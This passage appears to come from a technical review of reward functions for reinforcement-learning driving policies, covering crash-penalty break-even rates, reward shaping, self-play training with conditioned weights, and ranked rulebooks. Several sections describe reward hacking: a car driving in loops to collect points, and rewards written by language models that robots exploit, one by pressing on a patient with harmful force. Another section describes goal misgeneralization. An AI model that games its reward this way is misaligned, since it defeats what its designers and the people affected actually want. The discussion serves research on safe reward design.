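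The length of the route makes no difference here. If the car earns r points per kilometre and covers d kilometres per crash, it earns r · d points for every crash penalty C it pays. It breaks even when

C = r · d.

If a designer wants driving to be worthwhile only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres, the crash penalty must therefore be 10 × 1,000,000 = 10 million points. A penalty of 100 is too small by a factor of 100,000.

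For the junction in the table, p is 0.835. That is about five successful crossings per crash, and since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, the break-even rate is one crash per 110 metres. For the crowd, it is one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The appendix by Knox and colleagues prints the crash return for the crowd as −515.71, but the published reward gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to their 1.02 kilometres.)

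They compared these rates with police-reported crashes in the United States. For a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they multiplied the crash rate for that age group by 37, the estimated increase in risk from alcohol. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even the strictest, the one for the crowd, would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. This means the teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 kilometres, so a reward of 10 points per kilometre would need a crash penalty of 20,000 to require driving as safe as the teenager's. The comparison is rough, because police reports miss minor crashes that a simulator would count, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

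The result also depends on how many points a parked car loses. In the crowd task, the car loses 0.1 points per step until it arrives, and Knox and colleagues assume that a parked car keeps losing points for 120 seconds. If the limit were 240 seconds, parking would lose twice as many points, and driving would break even with parking at one crash per 0.42 kilometres. If parking lost no points, even a perfect drive would score worse than parking, because the car earns nothing for arriving. So the designer has to decide how to score staying parked before anyone can say whether the crash penalty is large enough.

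A car trained on a lenient reward will not necessarily crash at the break-even rate. A crash usually ends the drive, so the car also loses the reward for the rest of the route, and training therefore favours avoiding crashes that are easy to avoid. But a high return under such a reward is no evidence that the car is safe enough to use.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every feature in money, so that designers do not have to invent exchange rates between metres, seconds and injuries. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $11.6 million (the 2020 figure), based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If a kilometre of driving were worth a dollar to everyone it affects, and deaths were the only harm, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometres. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as breaking a traffic law, which can lead to a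 fine, time in court or prison.

### Penalties that teach a car to stay parked

One argument for small crash penalties is that a large one may stop a car from learning to drive. At the start of training, a car might crash once per kilometre. With a penalty of 10 million points per crash, it loses nearly 10 million points for each kilometre it drives, so it correctly learns not to move. It then gets no practice and never becomes good enough to drive.

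Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that the true reward describes the task and should not depend on how well the learner currently drives. Designers could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it as the car improves. By the formula above, a car that crashes once per kilometre will keep driving if the penalty is below 10. Once it crashes only once per 1,000 kilometres, the penalty can rise to almost 10,000, and eventually it can reach 10 million. The small early penalties help the car learn without changing the final objective.

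They left later researchers to test whether this works. The last stages would be expensive, because a car that crashes once in a million kilometres has to drive many millions more before anyone can tell whether a change to its policy made crashes rarer.

### Rewarding a manner of driving

A learner that earns a point only for reaching its destination may drive for a long time before it earns anything. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* by Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), which covers about 100 papers that used CARLA, lists such sparse rewards among the field's persistent problems. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour they expect to help, a practice called reward shaping.

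Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and judged that two more arguably did. Some of the rewards were for overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles. There were also penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering in any direction but straight ahead, or having the indicator on. These are rules of thumb about good driving, and each can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

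Features that measure real outcomes can also discourage good driving. For example, a fuel penalty discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. If the weights are right, though, the crash penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty, and any trade between the two improves the drive as a whole. However, trading a real outcome for a shaping reward can make the drive worse, because nobody wanted the shaped behaviour for its own sake.

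The proximity penalty in the earlier merge example could describe a real outcome or be shaping. If people dislike being close to other cars, closeness is a real outcome. If the penalty only stands in for the risk of a crash, it is shaping, and a reward that also has a crash penalty counts the same danger twice.

There is a safe way to shape a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

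F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′ without changing which policy is best. This is the potential shaping that makes it impossible to recover a driver's reward from her behaviour alone. Over a whole drive, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first and last terms:

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state),

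where T is the number of steps. If the potential is zero in every state that ends a drive, only −Φ(first state) remains. That is the same for every policy that starts from the same place, so it cannot affect their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, apart from changes that only rescale the original reward.

Suppose the potential is 10 points per kilometre covered, with no discount. A car that has driven half a kilometre has gained 5 points, but if it crashes there, its potential drops to zero and it loses them. A car that arrives also loses its points, so the true reward has to include something for arriving. Under the CARLA reward, a crashed car keeps its 500 points, so crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked.

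Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None separated it from the true reward or offered this kind of guarantee, and only two acknowledged using it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have also relied on direct shaping without the guarantee. The theorem concerns only the best policy, so a learner with limited training may do better with one shaping reward than another even when neither changes the best policy.

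### Loopholes and miscounted outcomes

If a car earns a point for every metre it moves towards its destination and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn points forever by driving in a loop. A loop that takes it 50 metres closer and then 50 metres back earns 50 points a lap. With potential shaping, the car would lose as many points on the way back as it earned on the way out.

Researchers often call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly blames the learner, which has correctly optimised a bad reward. They found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, possibly because the designers had noticed such behaviour in testing and changed the reward. They did find a milder one in the racing game, where the researchers reported that their car did not take the best line round the track, partly because its reward encouraged it to stay in the middle. One can check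 for a loophole by comparing the return of a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour with the return of the same drive without it. If the first is higher, the reward is probably at fault.

The situations in which a reward goes wrong are hard to find. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a scene that a rule of thumb had rated as easy. A simulated designer corrected her reward faster with scenes that a program had picked as informative than with scenes picked at random or for their difficulty.

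Other faults come from the choice of features. If a reward counts progress but leaves out the passengers' experience, it doesn't discourage harsh acceleration. If it penalises both collisions and repair bills, it counts damage to the car twice. The collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair bill also covers ordinary wear, so the designer can't just delete one of them and has to separate the parts and count each once.

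Progress is hard to measure. If it is measured by the fraction of the route completed, which is a natural choice, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second taxi for their own commutes.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards in their papers. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched how the car drove, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied.

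Knox and colleagues do not object to every use of this method. Watching a car accelerate harshly may remind a designer that she forgot about comfort, and changing the reward then makes it a better description of what she wants. She can also reasonably tune a shaping reward that she has kept separate from the true one. But she risks choosing weights that happen to suit one learning algorithm after brief training, and then using them with another algorithm or for much longer training.

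*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a simple game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

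They trained agents on 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by the agents' true scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, most pairs of rankings were also nearly unrelated. How well a reward works in one experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work in the next.

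They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the game. Participants received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true score alone, but 97% of participants added shaping. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% produced a reward whose best policy was correct, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

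Many of the mistakes came from rating each situation separately. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The order seemed sensible to the participant, but the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, whereas a trip to the food may leave it hungry and thirsty on the way back, losing 1 point per step. The penalty of 10 on the roundabout has the same fault. It looks severe for a single moment but is tiny compared with the reward for a whole drive.

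Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm, but the criterion was easy to meet. Participants counted if they had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the final one was better on average. The wrong rewards are stronger evidence of a problem, although they come from a single artificial game.

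Language models can now repeatedly write a reward, train a policy on it and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots, though not on cars. Most of the models' rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the models mainly adjust the coefficients, much as the human designers did. These rewards often score far better than human-written ones on the benchmarks, but a robot with a high score has not always done the task as people would want.

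In tests of walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

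### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers publish enough of their weights for a reader to repeat the break-even calculation. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a roadside computer to guide several cars through a junction. The reward adds 100 when all the cars get through and 0.5 per unit of distance for each car, and subtracts 50 for a collision. Smaller terms penalise near misses and abrupt changes in control. Yu and colleagues set the weights through "preliminary empirical tuning" over repeated training runs, and gave priority to avoiding collisions.

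Suppose distance is in metres, a collision ends the run, and the smaller penalties are zero. For one car on a 100-metre route, a completed run returns 150, a crash halfway returns 25 − 50 = −25, and parking returns 0. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than parking as long as fewer than six runs in seven (150/175) end in a crash. With six cars, the number the computer controlled in simulated tests, a crash when every car is halfway returns 150 − 50 = 100. The reward then fails even the ranking check, because it ranks a crash above parking.

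A weak crash penalty does not always produce a dangerous car, however. In trials on a university campus, the system stopped cars 8.5 metres from pedestrians. It had first learned from recordings of real traffic, and its reward included the penalty for near misses, so its caution did not come from the collision penalty alone.

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated car 1 point per unit of forward distance and subtracts 40 for a crash. If the unit is a metre, a car that crashes once every 40 metres scores zero on these two terms. The paper also gives a bonus of unstated size for finishing the route, which would make the reward even more lenient.

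Rewards that mostly depend on how the drive ends can have the same problem:

- In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. It can carry on after a crash, so a trip with one collision still returns 0.25, which is better than staying where it is. This reward contains no shaping.
- In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), arriving earns 100 and a collision costs 50. On these two terms alone, the car breaks even with two crashes for every arrival.
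- In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), arriving earns 25, hitting another vehicle costs 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15, the same as leaving the road. If every failed trip ended with the car hitting a pedestrian, these terms would break even at a failure rate of 62.5%.

The reward functions in the last two papers also reward or penalise behaviour during the drive, so the break-even rates for their full rewards would differ. These five papers show that researchers still publish crash penalties far too small for a real road, although the sample is too small to show how common such rewards are.

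Some researchers add a separate planner to prevent crashes instead of raising the penalty. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts only 2 points for a collision on a motorway and adds 0.4 for a lane change, so five lane changes offset one crash. Its planner restricts the car's movements to keep it a safe distance from other vehicles, with some slack when no solution would otherwise exist. The car completed all 100 test drives in light traffic and 84 of 100 in dense traffic. The planner makes the small penalty less important, but the failures in dense traffic show that the car still needs a sensible objective.

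*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a different form of reward, which scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. It multiplies progress by factors for qualities such as speed, comfort and position in the lane, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress. If the car crashes, the return for the whole stretch becomes −5, so progress made before a crash can't make crashing score better than standing still. However, the crash rate at which driving and standing still score the same on average depends on how much a good stretch earns. If a good stretch earns 5 points, that rate is one crash in every two stretches.

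Other researchers avoid using a single set of weights. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train a policy under many randomly drawn weights. Some designers replace the weighted sum with rules ranked by priority.

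## One driving policy trained on many reward weightings

To make a trained car leave more room, an engineer usually has to change its reward and train it again. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a driving system from Apple that avoids this retraining. Its single network was trained on a wide range of reward weights and takes the weights as an input, so an engineer can change the trade-off later by entering different numbers. The network learned without any recordings of human driving, through self-play, in which all the cars in a simulation share one network and learn from driving among each other.

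### Weights as an input

At the start of each training drive, every car gets its own random weights. At each step, the network receives the car's observations and weights and chooses an action. The simulator uses the same weights to compute the car's reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the return. Over many drives, the network is trained on similar traffic with different weights, and it gets the highest return by driving differently for each set of weights.

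The policy π(a | s, θ) chooses an action a from the state s and the reward weights θ, whereas an ordinary policy uses only the state. Training draws the weights at random and raises the average of θ·φ(ξ) over both the weights and the resulting trajectories ξ.

A network that did not receive the weights could not adjust its driving to them. In the earlier merge, suppose the delay penalty is always 1, while the proximity penalty is 4 in half the drives and 10 in the other half. Without the proximity penalty as an input, the network does best by using the average, 7. Merging ahead then scores −4.2 and merging behind −4.7, so the network always merges ahead. A network that receives the penalty can merge ahead when it is 4 and behind when it is 10.

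After training, changing the weights changes how the car drives. Setting the proximity penalty to 10, for example, makes it merge behind the other car at the next opportunity. The network responds reliably only to weights within the range used in training. A planner with a proximity penalty of 1,000 would keep well away from other cars, but a network trained only on penalties between 4 and 10 might behave unpredictably at that setting.

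A car cannot observe its neighbours' weights or destinations, so it has to be ready for drivers who yield and drivers who run red lights. The designers made traffic even less predictable by having up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments.

### The reward terms and their ranges

| Event or behaviour | Reward | Range of the random setting |
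|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Required distance: 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, cornering or jerk | −weight per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Facing against the direction of the lane | −weight × (1 + k × speed) per second | Weight: 0.00025 to 0.025; k: 0 to 1 |
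| Straying from the preferred position in the lane | Roughly −weight × distance per second | Weight: 0.00025 to 0.0075; position: −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Reversing | −weight per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving forward along the lane | +0.0025 per second | Fixed |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second | Fixed |

(Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that the network receives 12 reward parameters, but they give random ranges for only ten.)

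These ranges produce some strange drivers. With the highest settings for lane direction, a car going the wrong way at 10 metres per second loses about 0.28 points per second, so in four seconds it loses more than it earns by reaching its destination. With the lowest settings it loses only 0.00025 points per second and may well drive the wrong way to shorten its trip. A car that draws 0 for collisions and 0.1 for comfort loses less by hitting someone at 5 metres per second (0.5 points) than by braking hard for two seconds (about 0.7 points). The designers wanted such drivers in the simulation because the others then have to learn to avoid them.

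To find out which settings matter most, the researchers sampled 200 sets of weights, ran the policy with each set in various recorded road scenes and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by the required distance to the goal. The collision weight was not among the top six. This fits the earlier point that most traffic situations involve no conflict between safety and progress, so the collision weight rarely changes the car's path.

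Sisask et al. worked towards reproducing GIGAFLOW with public software. Their cars did not drive as well as GIGAFLOW's, but the researchers confirmed that changing the reward weights produced the intended range of behaviour.

### A billion kilometres of practice

A full training run simulated 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the stated price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. The driving network has only about 3 million parameters.

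The designers then tested the policy on three established benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which uses scenes recorded in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 93, 99 and 92, while the best earlier system scored 90, 92 and 83 when the designers reran it. But the new policy left the road more often than that system on two of the three sets.

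On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, the policy collided in 0.43% of 44,097 scenes. Replaying the original human driver's path led to a collision in 0.61% of them, although a replayed path can't react when the simulated traffic departs from the recording. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched the policy's collisions and judged that it could have avoided only five.

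The cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But every car in this test used the same policy with the weights set for safety, so the result shows only that the policy drives very safely among copies of itself. The cars also had exact information about the positions of those around them, and the designers made each vehicle appear slightly larger than it was.

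It also supports the earlier point that a small crash penalty need not produce a dangerous car. Even at the highest collision weight, the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is only 4 points, the same number the car earns for reaching four waypoints. But slowing down briefly to avoid the crash saves nearly all of those points, and with enough practice the car learns to do this almost every time it can.

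The policy is less successful at imitating people. On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best system trained on human data and 0.50 for a policy under which nobody moves. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions" that do not work with people. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars.

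The policy also has not had to interpret camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a GIGAFLOW policy as the teacher for a second network that must also perceive the road.

### Traffic that drives differently

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested what happens when a self-play policy meets drivers unlike itself. For some of the traffic, they trained a network in the same way as GIGAFLOW, with collision and off-road weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 3. They then chose settings for three kinds of driver:

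| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which the car loses points | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Off-road weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Time to collision below which the car loses points | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |

The aggressive cars overtook more and followed more closely, and the cautious ones left larger gaps and yielded at junctions. One cautious car reversed to make room for an aggressive car that was turning across its path. But the cautious cars broke the comfort limits more often than the normal ones, even though their comfort weight was twice as high. Their low speed limit and large safety margin kept forcing them to adjust their speed.

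Distelzweig and colleagues tested a separate self-play policy as the planner, with a fixed reward for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared it with PDM, a rule-based planner, and with a hybrid that switches to the learned policy when PDM finds no acceptable path. Each planner drove in 1,000 busy scenes. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or did not reach its goal. Otherwise it scored up to 100, depending on comfort and lane-keeping.

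| Planner | Copies of the self-play policy | Rule-based traffic | Recorded traffic | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| PDM | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| Combination | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 39.1 |

The self-play policy caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when driving among copies of itself, 4.0% among rule-based cars and 21.2% among recorded cars. The last figure is partly unfair because recorded cars follow their old paths whatever the policy does. But rule-based cars do react, and collisions with them were still eight times as common as with copies. Over 100 billion steps of training, the collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while the rate among rule-based cars showed no steady improvement.

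Distelzweig and colleagues think that random weights, as in GIGAFLOW, are an effective remedy because they expose the policy to many kinds of driver, but they note that this takes enormous amounts of training and that someone still has to choose the ranges for the weights. Their own results, from a tenth as many training steps as GIGAFLOW, give the remedy only weak support. With normal settings, their weight-conditioned network caused collisions in 3.7% of the busy scenes with rule-based traffic, compared with 4.0% for the policy with a fixed reward. The two networks also differed in their rewards and controls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random weights.

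### One weight for aggressiveness, or a word from the passenger

A designer may prefer one setting to ten. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) uses a single weight to measure how aggressive a driver is. Each car loses points in proportion to the square of the difference between its speed and 15 metres per second, and a higher weight on this term makes it less likely to slow down for others. "Stubborn" might be a better word than "aggressive", because a car with a high weight would also brake quickly if it were going faster than 15 metres per second.

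In their simulation, a car had to join a motorway lane among eight other cars. When the two cars nearest the gap were aggressive and the next two were not, the merging car let the first two pass and merged behind them. When all four were aggressive, it waited for all four to pass.

Yan and colleagues train a starting policy that can adapt to a new set of weights with about ten further training steps, instead of giving the network the weights as an input. In 5,000 tests, the adapted policy had no collisions, while a policy that started from ordinary training on a different set of weights had six. The adapted policy also drove slightly faster, but less smoothly. The adaptation relies on knowing every car's reward, so a car on a real road could not use it to work out which of its neighbours are aggressive.

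Passengers are unlikely to want to set weights. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, let them ask in their own words for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. These options are similar to the driving profiles in some commercial cars. A language model interprets the request and asks the passenger to confirm it. The model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but it mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for comfort.

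The system switches between two networks, one trained for fast driving and one for comfort. The fast network's reward gives up to 3 points per step for driving at the speed limit, while the comfortable network's gives up to 1.5 and subtracts the square of the jerk. Both subtract 50 for a collision. Each network made 25 simulated trips on a road with one lane in each direction, and neither had a collision. The fast one averaged 4.51 metres per second and the comfortable one 4.40, a difference of less than 3%, because traffic lights and the cars ahead limited both. They differed more in how closely they followed the car in front, with the comfortable network staying 6.4 seconds behind on average and the fast one 3.0 seconds.

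Two networks are simpler to train and check than one network with many settings, but they provide only two trade-offs. If one network took the weights as an input, the passenger could ask for slightly more comfort without anyone having to train another network.

### Whether the network pursues its reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against describing trained systems as wanting whatever their reward favours, as when we say that a car wants to avoid collisions because its reward penalises them. In his account, reward shapes a network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. The resulting network may pursue reward, or something that went along with reward in training, or it may have a collection of habits that hardly amount to a goal. Calling the reward function the agent's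 objective makes an assumption about what the agent pursues, which someone would have to establish by studying the agent.

GIGAFLOW's training algorithm shows how indirectly reward acts. In its simplest form, the update after an action a is

change in the network ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s, θ).

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation. A, the advantage, measures how much better things went than a second network, the critic, had predicted. The algorithm therefore responds to reward only when it differs from the critic's prediction. GIGAFLOW's designers discarded about 80% of the training steps because the advantage was close to zero. The critic estimates returns, but it shares no parameters with the driving network and is not needed for driving.

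The usual evidence that a policy can competently pursue the wrong goal comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, jumping skilfully over obstacles. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. GIGAFLOW's random reward weights and traffic lights similarly break up coincidences that the network might otherwise learn.

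GIGAFLOW's policy departs harmlessly from its reward when it waits at long red lights. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a delay of 10 seconds reduces the value of a waypoint just past a red light by 3.3%, and a delay of a minute reduces it by 18%. To maximise its reward, a car with a red-light weight of 0.1 should therefore wait 10 seconds but run a light that will stay red for a minute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this danger the "impatient nature of discounted reward maximization", and they limited red lights in training to 10 seconds to avoid it. The policy then also waited at the much longer lights in the benchmarks, because it has no memory and cannot distinguish a light that has just changed from one that has been red for a minute. The designers relied on the policy continuing to wait at these longer lights, even where running them would have earned more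 discounted reward.

A common reply to Turner is that we can still predict a well-trained policy's behaviour from its reward. Suppose a policy's average return is within 0.03 points of the best possible. A mistake that lowers the expected return by 3 points can then happen in at most one drive in a hundred, because more frequent mistakes would lower the average by more than 0.03 points. This holds whether the network pursues reward, avoids cars out of habit or works in some way nobody has thought of.

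Researchers can test such predictions directly on weight-conditioned policies by changing a reward setting and checking whether the driving changes accordingly. Distelzweig and colleagues started from the normal settings and changed one at a time. Lowering the speed limit from 20 to 10 metres per second reduced the average speed from 8.95 to 6.72. Removing the comfort penalty raised the number of comfort violations per drive from 0.62 to 5.12.

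The reward formulas explain two other results that look like failures. Cutting the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions only from 3.7% to 4.9%. The penalty adds a tenth of the car's speed to this weight, so at 9 metres per second it fell only from 3.9 to 1.2, which still leaves good reason to avoid a crash. Cutting the weight on lane alignment by a factor of about 50 had no clear effect. That term mainly penalises driving against the traffic. A car that points 15 degrees away from its lane loses only about five millionths of a point per second, so even a nearly perfect policy could ignore the loss.

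The second result also shows a weakness in the reply. A return close to the best possible guarantees little about behaviour that the reward barely counts, even if passengers care about it a great deal. Designers also can't easily tell how close a policy is to the best possible return, because nobody knows what that return is in busy traffic.

Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the situations in which someone measured the return. The self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues tested caused eight times as many collisions among rule-based cars as among its own copies, although its reward was the same. It had learned to avoid collisions with drivers who behaved as it did, whereas the agent in the coin game was skilfully pursuing a different goal. Predicting the policy's crashes would have required knowing both its reward weights and which cars it had trained with.

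## Ranked rules in place of a weighted sum

Even a policy that accepts many sets of weights applies one set at a time, and under any weighted sum a large enough gain in progress can outweigh the penalty for crossing a double line. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking driving rules by priority instead. A car that follows such a ranking breaks a lower rule, however badly, whenever this lets it comply better with a higher one. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, and used these "rulebooks" in its vehicles.

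### How a rulebook compares trajectories

Each rule is a function that gives a trajectory a score of zero if it complies and a higher score the more severe the violation. Censi and colleagues recommend grading violations because a car may have to break any rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could measure how long the car was over the limit, and a rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Slowing down would then lower the score even when the car cannot avoid a collision. The scheme does not forbid any trajectory, because the car has to choose one even if all the available options are bad.

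A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or they may have no set order. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. If the rules form a single ranked list, this is the lexicographic order, in which a rule matters only when the trajectories tie on every rule above it. If some rules have no set order, there may be no ranking between two trajectories.

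In one of the paper's examples, an obstacle is in the car's path and the car has four possible trajectories. A 1 in the table means the trajectory violates the rule.

| Trajectory | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer than a |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer than b |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

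Blockage ranks highest and length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither outranks the other. Trajectories b, c and d all beat a because they get past the obstacle, and c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But b and c are incomparable, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps and no higher rule separates them. The engineers may therefore let the car take either.

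Adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance determines the order from best to worst. The order is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks higher, and c, d, b, a if clearance does. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe that had to pass a stationary vehicle, the car stayed in its lane under the first order and crossed the boundary under the second.

In another test, two cars suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards the robot car, which is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and can brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. It needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. If its only rule penalises speed at impact, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake. If a rule against collisions that would be its own fault is ranked above that one, it stays in its lane and hits the car driving on the wrong side. With these two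 rules alone, it would stay in its lane even if that caused a severe crash and swerving would cause only a slight bump. Only a rule ranked above both, such as one on harm to people, could prevent that.

Censi and colleagues proved that engineers can rank rules whose order was left open, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A government could therefore fix the top priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Merging rules may involve a weighted sum, so a rulebook can still contain weights, but they set trade-offs only between rules of the same rank. The company's production code had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups.

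### Tests against weighted rewards

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in the CARLA simulator, at junctions without traffic signals. They ranked five objectives: safety, risk reduction, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their network estimates a separate distribution of returns for each objective. Starting with safety, it discards every action that is clearly worse than another, repeats this for each objective in turn, and picks at random from the actions that are left. Differences smaller than a set tolerance count as ties. The researchers warn that without this tolerance, a car might stand still for a negligible gain in clearance.

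| Method | Success, medium traffic | Success, densest traffic | Collisions, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 70.4% | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 63.7% | 35.3% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4, comparing only the worst outcomes | 51.8% | 22.4% | 73.8% |

The best ranked version did clearly better than the weighted sums, although it still crashed in more than a third of drives in dense traffic. Ranking alone did not produce the improvement, because most of the advantage disappeared with a looser tolerance, and a version that compared actions only by their worst outcomes crashed far more often than the weighted sums.

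The weighted sums also used only one set of weights, from *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which arranges the parts of the reward in a hierarchy and gives each level a weight. The experiment therefore shows only that ranking beat this weighting, and other weights might have done better.

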